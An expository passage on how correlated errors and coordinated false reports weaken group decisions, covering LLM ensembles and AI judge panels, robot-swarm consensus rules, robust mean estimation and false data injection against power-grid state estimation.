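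The crash also depended on how the crew carried out the low-speed check, since the aircraft flew for about 40 minutes after the sensors froze. FlightGlobal reports that the Airbus manual for check flights sets this check at about 14,000 feet, while the crew began it below 4,100. The BEA found that the pilots had no training for check flights and improvised the programme. They did not read out the minimum speeds beforehand, so they had no figure to compare with the speed limits on their displays, which were too low because of the frozen sensors. They let the aircraft slow down while they waited for a protection that could not activate.

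The automatic trim also made recovery harder. As the aircraft slowed, the trim system had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. After the stall warning, the controls switched to a mode without automatic trim, and nobody moved the trim wheel by hand. When the pilots applied full power, the thrust pushed the nose up further. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first warning. The investigators also listed fatigue and poor coordination between the three pilots in the cockpit as probable contributors, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The correlated failure had disabled a safeguard without anyone noticing, and the crew's decisions made the flight depend on it.

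### Language models that make the same mistake

People who combine several language models often choose models from different companies, hoping their errors will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. Helm, run at Stanford, had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard on the model-sharing platform HuggingFace had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

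On Helm, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong options, so random mistakes would agree a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random mistakes.

The pairwise correlation ρ describes how often two models are wrong on the same question, whereas these figures from Kim and colleagues measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. If two of three models are wrong, their answer wins the vote when they agree, and the vote is a three-way tie when they don't. On Helm's average figure, they agree 60% of the time.

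The comparison with random mistakes probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because exam writers include plausible wrong options that human candidates would also agree on more often than chance. But agreement on a wrong answer has the same effect on a vote whether it comes from the models or from the question.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss. The figure rises to about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average accuracy and falls to 52% for two models one standard deviation below. Sharing a developer adds only two points. On HuggingFace, where Kim and colleagues could also account for the models' design, sharing a developer adds about seven points and sharing a base architecture adds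 about eight. Accuracy still predicts agreement there after controlling for these shared features.

Kim and colleagues show this pattern but do not establish its cause. One explanation they mention is that different models may develop similar internal representations of text as they improve. Another possibility is that accurate models make few careless mistakes, so they mostly miss questions that have one very tempting wrong option or a mistaken official answer. Good models would naturally choose the same option on such questions, which would make the correlation partly a feature of the exam. Under either explanation, replacing weak members with strong ones makes a group more accurate but less diverse, so it gains less from combining answers.

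In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. People rated 450 of these pairs by hand. Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences across models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This figure calls for more caution than the exam results because a human rater's mistake shifts every model's difference in the same direction, which can make the models look correlated even if their own errors are unrelated.

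They also simulated 20 firms that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have been left out (0.75²⁰). Some of that gap is legitimate, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly at every firm. But an applicant whom the models score too low also has little chance of finding a firm that scores them higher.

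Language models are often used to grade other models, and shared mistakes distort these grades too. When both models give the same wrong answer, the grader marks it as correct. On Helm, each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most of all for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked them down on questions it had got wrong itself.

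### Committees of AI judges

Li and Hai measured how often models are wrong on the same item, which is an input to the previous section's one-factor model. They asked 28 models to approve or reject items with known answers in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematical problems, reviewing code, and telling true statements from common misconceptions. Each model judged 1,557 items four times, once at temperature 0, which makes its output as predictable as possible, and three times at temperature 0.7, which adds randomness. This gave 174,384 votes. For each pair of models, they calculated the latent correlation ρ_L that would produce the observed number of joint errors, separately for good and bad items.

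Asking the same model again gave almost no new information. The median latent correlation between repeated judgments by one model was 1.00, and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three such judgments lowered the expected loss by only 0.001 on average.

Openly available models from different families, that is, separately developed lines of models, did better but were still far from independent. Their average latent correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. This matches the previous section's example, in which each member is right 80% of the time and even an unlimited committee errs 14% of the time. But the correlations varied widely between pairs. Over the middle 90% of the estimates, an unlimited committee's error would range from about 4% to 18%, compared with 20% for a single member. The choice of members therefore matters a great deal, but family is a poor guide to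 it. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being in the same family and making the same errors on bad items.

These averages leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their votes vary too little to give an estimate. The results come from four tests with one correct verdict per item, so they may not apply to more open-ended work.

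Li and Hai also examined what a committee gains from knowing the correlations among its members. A committee can require more approvals than a simple majority if accepting a bad proposal would be very harmful, or fewer if rejecting a good one would be harmful. They scored each rule by adding the share of good proposals it rejected to a weighted share of the bad proposals it accepted, then multiplying the sum by 100. The weights ranged from a quarter to four.

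A plain majority vote had an average loss of 60.25. Setting the number of required approvals according to the costs and each model's error rates, but treating errors as independent, lowered the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations lowered it to 50.77. That last gain of 1.73 has a 95% interval of 0.68 to 2.33, so it is probably real, but it is less than a fifth of the total improvement.

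The correlations were more useful for predicting losses than for reducing them. Including them cut the typical error of the predicted losses from 0.193 to 0.088 on items not used in the estimates. It makes sense that they helped less with reducing losses, because a new threshold only trades wrong approvals for wrong rejections and cannot supply information that every member lacks. An organisation that ignores correlation may therefore choose a nearly adequate rule but badly misjudge how safe it is.

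### A majority that loses to its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. The test included 305 four-option multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The models answered from memory, at temperature 0. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and the weakest scored 0.577. Reportedly, a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, and for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

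The best model got 276 questions right and the majority 257. A majority can do worse than its best member even without any correlation, because every model's vote counts equally. But weak members alone do not explain the majority's score of 0.843. If all 15 models were as weak as the weakest, with independent errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, their most common answer would be right about 96% of the time. The real models were each at least as accurate as these hypothetical ones, so they must have shared many of their mistakes.

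Random guessing could produce a result as high as 98.4%, so the figure is only weak evidence that the group knew much more than its vote revealed. If 15 people guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A right answer somewhere in the group therefore need not reflect knowledge, and it is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Choosing the best model poses a similar but milder difficulty, because it requires first testing the models on questions with known answers. A user with such a test would have done better here by relying on the best model than by polling all of them.

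### When repeated samples do help

Despite these results, voting over repeated answers from a single model can work well. In self-consistency, a model solves the same problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. Ron and colleagues cite experiments in which this made generated code more accurate. The near-perfect correlation that Li and Hai found is compatible with such gains, because the gains depend on how a model's answers vary on a single question.

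A large vote settles on the answer that a single member is most likely to give. Repetition therefore helps on an arithmetic problem that the model usually solves, especially if its errors lead to many different wrong numbers, but hurts on a question that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. If 70% of its attempts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, a vote of 21 attempts is right only about 3% of the time.

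The benefit over a whole test depends on how many questions of each kind it contains and how much the answers vary. Multi-step calculations are favourable because a slip can occur at any step, and different slips usually give different results. Decisions to approve or reject an item are unfavourable because all wrong answers are the same, and in Li and Hai's tasks the models seldom changed their verdict when asked again. Legal questions that depend on remembering a rule are probably unfavourable too, because a model that has learned the wrong rule will usually repeat it, and other models may have learned the same one. Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions showed the same pattern, and averaging barely helped on them.

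Repeated sampling can also help without a vote. Ron and colleagues cite studies in which sampling many programs from one model raised the chance that at least one solved the task. A programmer with good tests can run all the candidates and keep one that passes, even if most of the others share a fault. No comparable test exists for most questions of law, so the majority would outvote a minority of models that answered correctly.

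## How one false report moves the average and the group after it

Unlike correlated errors, which do harm when many members go wrong together, a false report can do harm on its own. The amount of harm depends on the rule that combines the report with the others and on how often the group applies that rule.

### A single round

Suppose that one member of a group of n should have reported x but reports s instead. The sum of the reports changes by s − x, so the mean changes by

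(s − x)/n.

If one of the 20 tile-counting robots reports 0 when it should have reported 0.75, the mean falls by 0.75/20 = 0.0375, from 0.75 to 0.7125. That is about 1.7 times the standard deviation that independent noise gives the mean of 20 readings (0.0224). As the swarm grows, the shift from a single false report shrinks faster than the noise (as 1/n rather than 1/√n), but it stays larger than the noise until the swarm has about 56 robots. If one robot in every 20 always reports 0, the mean is 0.0375 too low however large the swarm is.

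The white fraction must be between 0 and 1, which limits how far a false report can move the mean. Replacing a report of 0.75 with a false one can lower the mean of 20 reports by at most 0.0375 or raise it by at most 0.0125. A measurement of distance or radiation may have no such limit, and a robot that knows the other reports can then choose the mean. If the other 19 reports average 0.75, the robot can make the mean 0.50 by reporting 20 × 0.50 − 19 × 0.75 = −4.25. By the same arithmetic, one participant in the joint training of a model can set the averaged update to any value.

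The breakdown point measures this weakness as the smallest fraction of false values that can push an aggregate arbitrarily far. A single false value of unlimited size can do this to a mean, so the mean of n reports has a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as the group grows. The median has a breakdown point of about one half.

The breakdown point allows false values to be arbitrarily large, so it overstates the mean's weakness when values have a fixed range. The mean of 20 white fractions reaches 0 only if all 20 robots report 0. Rejecting impossible values is therefore a simple and fairly effective protection for a single average, but it does little for a group that averages repeatedly.

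### Repeated averaging

Now let the 20 robots run the linear consensus protocol, with every robot in contact with every other and all weights equal. One robot is stubborn and repeats s in every round. After the first round, the 19 honest robots all hold the same value, because they have all averaged the same 20 numbers. In each later round they average 19 copies of that value with one copy of s:

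x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + 0.05 s.

The distance between x and s therefore shrinks by 5% per round, which gives

x(t) = s + (x(0) − s)(0.95)^t,

where x(0) is the average of the honest robots' first readings.

With x(0) = 0.75 and s = 0, the honest value falls to 0.71 after one round, 0.37 after 14 and 0.07 after 45. After 71 rounds it drops below 0.02, so all 20 estimates lie within 0.02 of each other, which is the test for consensus that Strobel and colleagues use. The swarm has then agreed on an answer that is wrong by about 75 percentage points.

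A larger group reaches the same final value, but more slowly. With n members, the distance to that value halves in about 0.69n rounds, or roughly 690 rounds for a thousand robots. The honest readings determine only where the group starts. If one stubborn robot always reports 0 and another always reports 0.6, the rest settle at 0.3 whatever the floor looks like.

This can happen even when the robots are not all in direct contact. The Metropolis weights described earlier normally keep the total of all values constant, but a stubborn robot changes the total because its neighbours move towards it and it never moves towards them. Suppose the three robots in a line, A–B–C, have readings of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.75, and A never updates. After one exchange, B is at 0.75 and C at 0.80, and the total has fallen from 2.25 to 2.15. It keeps falling until B and C both reach 0.60, although C never receives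 A's value directly. A need not be malicious, since a robot with a broken receiver and a working transmitter behaves the same way.

### Fresh readings as an anchor

In the tile-counting swarm, each new estimate includes a fresh reading of the floor, so the truth keeps entering the calculation alongside the lie.

A rough calculation, which does not come from Strobel and colleagues, shows where the two balance. Suppose that an honest robot has d neighbours on average, that a fraction q of them report s, and that the honest ones all hold the same estimate x. The robot averages its fresh reading r with what it hears, so a settled estimate must satisfy

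x = (r + d(1 − q)x + dqs) / (1 + d),

and solving for x gives

x = (r + dqs) / (1 + dq).

If one of an honest robot's 19 possible neighbours is a liar, q = 1/19. With r = 0.75, s = 0 and d = 2.4, the estimate settles at about 0.67, which is 0.08 lower than it would be without the liar. The median harm in Strobel and colleagues' simulations was more than 0.10. The calculation may underestimate the harm because 2.4 is the number of robots in range at one moment, and a moving robot can hear from more than that in 45 seconds.

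The lie does over twice as much damage here as in a single mean of 20, because the honest robots pass on estimates that it has already lowered. The damage grows with the number of neighbours, as these estimates for one robot that always reports 0 show:

| Neighbours per robot | Swarm of 20 | Swarm of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| All other robots | 0.375 | 0.375 |

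If every robot receives reports from every other robot, the estimate settles halfway between the true value and the false report, however large the swarm is. In each round, a robot counts its own reading once and the false report once, and all the other reports repeat the current estimate. Adding robots therefore helps only if each one receives reports from a small part of the swarm.

A robot could also give more weight to its own reading. If that reading counts for half and the neighbours' average for the other half, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 0.7125 and half the harm. But the robot also keeps half of its own noise. With σ = 0.10, that contributes 0.05 to its typical error, compared with 0.03 when it weights its own reading and those of its 2.4 neighbours equally.

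### Groups that copy opinions

Swarms often have to choose between options, such as two sites, rather than estimate a number. Under the simplest rule, the voter model, each robot occasionally adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. On average, this works the same way as repeated averaging and has the same weakness.

Suppose that 19 honest robots favour option A and one stubborn robot always favours B. If each honest robot copies one of the other 19 at random in every round, the expected share favouring A falls by 1/19 of its current value each round and halves in about 13 rounds. The actual share fluctuates and can rise for a while, but the group can never settle on A because honest robots can always copy the stubborn one. Once every robot favours B, the group stays there because there is no robot left to copy A from.

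When there are stubborn robots on both sides, the group instead never settles on an option. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, tested this with 100 Kilobots, small robots that exchange infrared messages over about 10 cm. With two stubborn robots for each of two equally good options, the other 96 spent most of an hour undecided, and any majority was soon lost.

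When options differ in quality, designers usually have each robot advertise its option for longer the more highly it rates that option. This weighted voter model favours the better option and gives some protection against stubborn robots. *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) gives equations for how much protection it provides in a large group where any agent can meet any other. The better option has quality 1 and the worse has quality g. For every honest agent there are z stubborn agents, who advertise the worse option as often as they can.

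Let A and B be the shares of honest agents who favour the better and the worse option. Agents move from worse to better at a rate proportional to B × A, and from better to worse at a rate proportional to A × (gB + z). The two flows balance when

B = z / (1 − g).

If the worse option is 90% as good as the better one, three stubborn agents per 100 honest ones keep 30% of the honest agents on the wrong side. With more than three, the better option falls short of the 70% that Antonic and colleagues count as a decision. Seven bring 70% of the honest agents to the worse option, and ten bring all of them. If the worse option is only half as good, it takes 15, 35 and 50 stubborn agents to have the same effects. Decisions between close options are therefore the easiest to disrupt. Choosing an option that is 90% as good may do little harm, but failing to decide at all can do a great deal.

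De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues (2021), in *Robot swarm democracy*, found a threshold of similar size in simulations of 1,000 agents. When all the other agents could judge quality, the better option generally won until stubborn supporters of the worse one made up more than about 10% of the group. When none of them could, the larger stubborn faction nearly always won, even if it was only slightly larger and the opposing option was twice as good. The 10% is only a rough guide, because the threshold rises with the difference in quality. In trials with 20 Kilobots, a much better option could still win against five stubborn robots.

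### Why majority rules resist small minorities

Under a majority rule, a robot polls several neighbours and adopts the opinion most of them hold. One stubborn robot can no longer convert another robot unless others in the sample agree with it.

Consider a large group with two equally good options, in which every honest agent starts on the right side and polls three random others. If a fraction p of the whole group favours the wrong option, an honest agent finds at least two of them in its sample with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.05 that probability is only 0.007, so the wrong opinion wins far fewer followers than it would under copying. If a fraction z of the whole group is stubborn, the wrong opinion settles where

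p = z + (1 − z)(3p² − 2p³).

This equation has a solution with p below one half only if z is at most 1/9, or about 11%. With 10% stubborn agents, 17% of the group favours the wrong option at any time, and the right one keeps a safe majority. With 12%, the wrong option gradually takes over the whole group. Polling five others raises the limit to about 17%, and the limit approaches one half as the sample grows.

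*Keep calm and vote on*, by Canciani, Talamali and colleagues, simulated a swarm of 100 robots that had to find and choose the best of four sites, where the other three were 40% as good. With most of the methods tested, five stubborn robots that all advertised the same inferior site could make the swarm choose it. The two methods that used a majority rule resisted this best.

The attack was more effective than the balance formula for copying predicts, since that formula gives the inferior site only about 9% of the honest robots. The starting conditions probably explain the difference. The honest robots began without opinions and first had to find the sites, while the stubborn ones sent a message at every time step. The swarm also counted as decided once 80 robots agreed, so the inferior site could win with an early lead before the best site gained much support.

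Majority rules require more communication than copying. In the equations of Antonic and colleagues, a robot that polls eight neighbours reads eight messages for every one that a copying robot reads. They found that 15% to 20% of the robots could use the copying rule without making the swarm's decisions worse on average, as long as robots switch opinions directly. Canciani and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule, under which a robot changes its mind only if three polled neighbours all agree. On harder problems, swarms with this rule failed to reach a decision even when no robot was malicious.

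De Masi and colleagues instead judged copying to be the safer rule against stubborn supporters of the worse option. Their swarms started evenly split and their robots polled very few neighbours, so chance could decide early on which side got ahead. A majority rule amplifies whichever side is ahead, so a group may have two stable outcomes, one right and one wrong. The two findings are compatible because the equations of Antonic and colleagues leave out chance. They also start from a nearly even split, but under a majority rule the better option loses its tiny initial lead only if the stubborn agents outweigh its advantage in quality.

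### Cross-inhibition and the undecided state

Robots can gain similar protection without polling several neighbours by using cross-inhibition, a rule that researchers took from honeybees choosing a nest site. A robot that receives an opposing opinion becomes undecided instead of adopting it. An undecided robot sends no messages and adopts the next opinion it receives.

Suppose 10% of the messages a robot hears are false. A copying robot then spends 10% of its time on the false side. Under cross-inhibition, a robot switches from the true opinion to the false one only if it hears two false messages in a row. The first makes it undecided, and the second recruits it. The odds that it holds the false opinion rather than the true one are therefore the square of the odds that a message is false, or (1/9)² = 1/81. It spends about 1% of its time on the false side and 10% undecided.

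Reina and colleagues compared the two rules on their 100 Kilobots, which started evenly split between two equally good options. With ten stubborn robots on each side, the 80 copying robots reached no agreement within an hour. The same number using cross-inhibition quickly agreed on one option and kept to it. With 15 stubborn robots on each side, the remaining 70 often formed a large majority, but the majority switched options more than once during the hour.

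Their equations for a large group predict this pattern. If a fraction z of the group is stubborn on each side, the shares of the group that are free to change and favour either option settle at

½(1 − 3z ± √((1 − z)(1 − 5z))).

For z = 0.10, this gives about 69 of 100 robots on one side and one or two on the other, not counting the stubborn ones. For z = 0.15, it gives about 51 against four, and chance can overturn this smaller lead more easily. The square root reaches zero at z = 0.20, so the group can reach a consensus as long as less than 40% of it is stubborn.

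That 40% applies only if the stubborn robots are evenly split, so they partly cancel each other. If they all favour the same option, the same equations give a limit of 1 − √3/2, or about 13%, for a group that starts on the other side. The rules then compare as follows, again for large groups, equally good options and random meetings.

| Rule | Largest one-sided stubborn minority that an existing consensus survives |
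|---|---|
| Copy one neighbour | None |
| Majority of three | 11% |
| Cross-inhibition | 13% |
| Majority of five | 17% |

Another team reached nearly the same defence through logic. It gave robots a third truth value, "undecided", between "A is best" and "B is best". When two robots disagree, the one updating its opinion becomes undecided. When only one of them is undecided, the updating robot ends up with the decided robot's opinion. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017) reports a test with 400 Kilobots, two options with qualities of 9 and 7, and on average 10% of the robots signalling at random. All the working robots agreed on the better option in just over four minutes. The weighted voter model was faster, but with it, on average, fewer than 90% of them chose that option. Random signals are an easier test than a stubborn minority, since half of them support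 the better option.

Cross-inhibition also stabilises mistakes. Reina and colleagues found that a group using the weighted voter model can soon abandon a consensus on the worse option, while a group using cross-inhibition may keep it for a very long time if the options are similar. Zakir, Carletti and colleagues confirmed this over a wider range of conditions in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), using equations, simulations and 24 runs with 50 robots. They varied how often a robot updates its opinion based on something other than its honest neighbours' views, such as a stubborn robot's message or an altered message.

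When the options differed in quality by 8%, copying produced a stable majority only if such influences made up no more than about 5% of updates. Cross-inhibition kept a clear majority up to about 40%, or 17% if robots skipped the undecided state when responding to these influences. The majority did not always favour the better option. A moderate amount of such influence made cross-inhibition more accurate, because it destabilised a consensus on the worse option before a consensus on the better one. This benefit shrinks or disappears when the influence mostly favours the worse option.

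The evidence is less clear on whether a swarm should combine cross-inhibition with a majority rule. The combination did best in Canciani and colleagues' simulations with robots that always oppose the majority. In the equations of Antonic and colleagues, cross-inhibition does better than direct switching when robots copy one neighbour, but worse when they follow a majority. Both measures make robots slower to switch opinions, so the added delay and deadlock from using both may outweigh the extra protection.

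### Informed minorities and false ones

The formula for the stubborn robot also applies when s is true. Suppose someone repaints the floor so that only 25% of it is white, and 19 robots go on averaging their old estimates while one keeps reporting the new value. The 19 robots' estimates move halfway to the true value in 14 rounds, as fast as they would move toward a false one.

Some swarms depend on this openness. De Masi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a swarm needed a few stubborn robots to adapt when the quality of the sites changed. Once every robot favours site A, none visits or advertises site B, so the swarm cannot learn that B has improved. A robot that always favours B keeps advertising it, so the swarm can still switch. While A remains the better site, however, that robot makes false reports, and too many robots like it prevent the swarm from choosing A.

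The range of communication involves a similar choice. In a 2021 *Science Robotics* study, summarised in Complexity Digest's *When less is more* (2021), robots that could all hear each other tended to keep an outdated choice. When they shared information only locally, a few informed robots could win over the rest. One of the researchers, writing in The Next Web (2021), attributes the improvement to robots passing on information one by one instead of to everyone at once. Presumably, robots near a better option can convert each other more easily if they don't also hear the rest of the swarm repeating the old opinion. A cluster of liars could convert their neighbours in the same way. In the averaging swarm, by contrast, local communication limited the harm from a single liar, because each robot gave its own reading more weight.

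Zakir and colleagues show that stubborn robots, altered messages and a robot's own observations all enter the equations for a group's opinion in the same form. A rule for combining opinions therefore cannot favour true minorities over false ones unless it also uses evidence about the options. In De Masi and colleagues' simulations, that evidence came from agents who could measure quality. Under a majority rule with 5% of the group stubbornly supporting the worse option, the better one prevailed if it was at least 1.2 times as good and enough of the other agents could measure quality. With 10%, it had to be at least 1.4 times as good. A larger share of agents had to be able to measure quality when the two options were closer.

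## Why a coordinated attack differs from random noise

An attacker who controls several members can plan their reports together, taking into account how the group screens and combines reports. Random errors of the same number and size usually do much less harm.

### Errors that point the same way

Suppose that a group discards any report that is off by more than a tolerance τ, and that k faulty members escape notice because each is off by just τ. If the faults are independent, each is as likely to be too high as too low. The sum of the k errors then has variance kτ², so the mean of n reports typically shifts by

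τ√k/n.

If the k members coordinate, their errors all have the same sign and the mean shifts by

kτ/n.

Coordination therefore multiplies the shift by √k. With nine faulty robots among the 20 on the tile floor and τ = 0.10, independent faults shift the mean by about 3 × 0.10/20 = 0.015, which is less than the 0.0224 that independent noise gives the mean of 20 readings. Coordinated faults shift it by 9 × 0.10/20 = 0.045, about twice the noise. The probability that nine independent errors would all point the same way is only 1 in 256.

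In a large group, a small proportion of coordinated members can outweigh the noise. If k members each lie by one standard deviation of an honest report (τ = σ), they shift the mean by kσ/n. This shift equals the standard deviation of the mean, σ/√n, when k = √n, which is four or five members out of 20 but only 1% of a group of 10,000, or 100 members. None of those 100 reports looks unusual, since about a third of honest reports are off by at least σ.

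Experiments with panels of AI judges show that the kind of error matters as well as its size. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) corrupted some of the judges' scores and compared the plain mean with a rule that discounts outlying scores. The rule was more accurate than the mean when the corruption was biased, but not when it was unbiased bell-curve noise, for which the mean is the best choice.

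Coordination is also harder to spot when each report is a long list of numbers, such as an update to a model. If a report has d numbers, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, an honest report typically lies about σ√d from the truth. A false report can lie equally far away with all its error in one chosen direction. If a fraction ε of the members send such reports, the mean moves by εσ√d in that direction. With ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000,000, that is 10σ, although no false report is further from the truth than a typical honest one. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that in high dimensions it may be impossible to identify outliers one by one, even when together they move the mean a long way. Attackers exploit this in joint training by making small, coordinated changes to their updates.

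### A floor that more members cannot lower

Independent errors cancel as a group grows, so the error of the mean approaches zero. If a fixed fraction ε of the reports is adversarial, no method of combining them guarantees this. Diakonikolas and Kane state that when honest reports follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the worst-case error of any estimator is at least of order εσ, however many reports it uses.

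The limit holds even in Huber's contamination model, where the attacker cannot see the honest reports. In this model, each report is honest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from a distribution the attacker chose in advance.

Suppose the true value is one of two numbers a small distance Δ apart. Honest reports follow a bell curve centered on the true value, and the two possible curves overlap almost completely. Whichever value is true, the attacker adds false reports where the other value's curve is higher. When Δ is small enough, both cases produce exactly the same mixture of reports. No estimator can then tell the two cases apart, so in at least one of them its average error is Δ/2 or more. Collecting more reports doesn't reduce this minimum error, because it only measures the same mixture more precisely.

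Acharya and colleagues give the largest separation that an attacker can hide in this way:

Δ = 2σ Φ⁻¹(½ + ε/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. For ε = 0.10, this gives Δ = 0.28σ and an unavoidable error of 0.14σ. On the tile floor, where σ = 0.10, the swarm could not tell a white fraction of 0.750 from one of 0.778. Its best answer would be about 0.764, which is wrong by 0.014 in either case. The false reports would not have to be extreme, as a typical one would lie about 0.13 from that midpoint, and honest readings often stray that far.

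The mean of 51 independent honest readings has the same typical error of 0.014. So in a swarm with 10% liars and more than about 50 robots, the liars limit accuracy more than the noise does. *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024) gives a similar rule of thumb, that the floor applies once n reaches 1/ε², which is 100 reports for ε = 0.10 and 400 for ε = 0.05. The floor also rises faster than the share of liars, reaching 0.57σ at ε = 0.30 and growing without limit as ε approaches one half.

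Liars also make the remaining noise harder to average out. With k false reports among N, the worst-case random error is comparable to that of N − 2k honest reports, according to *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026). Ten liars in a group of 100 can therefore reduce precision about as much as losing 20 members.

If the group knows only that the variance of honest reports is at most σ², without knowing the shape of their distribution, the floor rises to order σ√ε. Suppose that 99 of 100 radiation sensors report the background level and one reports a much higher value. That sensor may have found a small hot spot, or it may be lying. A variance of σ² allows a fraction ε of the true readings to lie about σ/√ε away from the rest, which moves the true mean by about

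ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

Discarding the high reading causes an error of this size if the hot spot is real, and keeping it causes the same error if the report is false. With ε = 0.01, the best compromise is off by about 0.05σ. If honest reports follow a bell curve, the smallest achievable error is only 0.013σ, because an honest reading would almost never be that far from the rest.

All these floors assume that the attacker's share of the group stays fixed as the group grows. Ten liars are 10% of 100 members but 0.1% of 10,000, so adding honest members helps against a fixed number of liars. It helps less when one attacker can pose as many members, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

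### Reports that follow the filter

A group can defend itself by rejecting reports that differ too much from its running mean. This works well against a robot that always reports 0 on a floor that is 75% white. But an attacker who knows the rule can report a value just inside the tolerance and choose a new value whenever the mean moves.

Let m be the running mean and θ the true value, and suppose that the filter accepts only reports within τ of m. A fraction φ of the members always report m − δ, where δ is slightly smaller than τ. The others report θ exactly, with no noise. The mean stops moving when it equals the average of the reports it accepts:

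m = (1 − φ)θ + φ(m − δ).

Solving for m gives

m = θ − φδ/(1 − φ).

The mean therefore settles φδ/(1 − φ) below the truth. With δ = 0.09, the gap is 0.01 if 10% of the members lie and 0.045 if a third do. The filter still accepts every report, so it does not flag the attack.

Once the gap exceeds τ, however, the honest reports lie outside the tolerance and the filter rejects them. From then on it accepts only the false ones. The liars can keep reporting δ below the latest mean and drag it down as far as they like, and the honest members can no longer pull it back. This happens when φδ/(1 − φ) is greater than τ, or

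φ > τ/(τ + δ).

For τ = 0.10 and δ = 0.09, the tipping fraction is 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) uses the same values in simulations of robots that report just inside a threshold.

The tipping fraction above one half depends on honest reports having no noise. Suppose instead that they scatter around θ and that the liars have already pulled the mean below θ. The filter then rejects honest reports high enough to be more than τ above the mean, but usually accepts those equally far below θ. The remaining honest reports are therefore too low on average, and there are fewer of them, so they pull the mean back less strongly.

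The same balance gives the following tipping fractions if honest reports follow a bell curve and the mean moves in small steps. The tolerance is again 0.10 and the lies are 0.09 below the mean.

| Standard deviation of honest reports | Fraction of liars that tips the filter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 0.02 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.10 | 13% |

The last row has the same noise as the tile-counting robots' readings. A tolerance of one standard deviation rejects about a third of honest reports even when nobody lies, so this filter is much too strict for these readings. With a tolerance of 0.30 and liars reporting 0.29 below the mean, the tipping fraction rises to about a third. No tolerance can raise it above about one half against liars who stay just inside the limit, because a wider tolerance also admits larger lies.

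Detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like have the same weakness. One simple kind accepts new data that lie close to the running mean of earlier data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) measured how much false data an attacker needs to shift that mean until the detector accepts an attack as normal. For 20 attacks on real traffic, the number of points the attacker had to replace was between 0% and 35% of the number the detector originally learned from. The analysis assumed that the attacker fully controls the incoming data, which most attackers could not do.

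### Errors that fit the system's own model

A system with related measurements can check them against one another. If two pipes join, for example, the flow after the junction should equal the sum of the flows before it. Suppose the true flows are 3, 5 and 8. If only the first reading is too high by 1, the readings are 4, 5 and 8, which fail the check. If the total is also too high by 1, the readings are 4, 5 and 9, which pass although two of the three are wrong.

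The general version of this check is a residual test. Suppose that the measurements z depend on unknown quantities x through

z = Hx + e,

where H is a known matrix and e is the measurement error. The system computes an estimate x̂ from z and compares the actual measurements with those the estimate predicts. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold, the system concludes that some measurements are bad.

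Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that some errors leave this residual unchanged. The usual estimate is linear, so x̂ = Kz for a matrix K with KH equal to the identity matrix. If an attacker adds the error Hc to the measurements, the estimate becomes

K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

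The attack moves the estimate by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes, but leaves the residual unchanged. The system would have received exactly the same measurements if the true quantities had been x + c.

Random errors rarely fit the model so well. When m equally accurate measurements are used to estimate p unknowns, on average (m − p)/m of the squared error appears in the residual. With three times as many measurements as unknowns, that share is two thirds. A large random error therefore usually pushes the residual over the threshold, and adding redundant measurements makes the error easier to detect. Redundancy doesn't expose an error of the form Hc if the attacker can change every measurement that would contradict it.

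Liu and colleagues show that existing methods for handling correlated bad measurements also fail to catch the attack, because they rely on the same residual to detect that anything is wrong. The attacker must know H and be able to alter the right measurements, so protecting some of them or keeping the model secret can make the attack harder. Liu and colleagues analysed linear models, but Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found that residual tests on nonlinear models can also miss false data that are consistent with the model.

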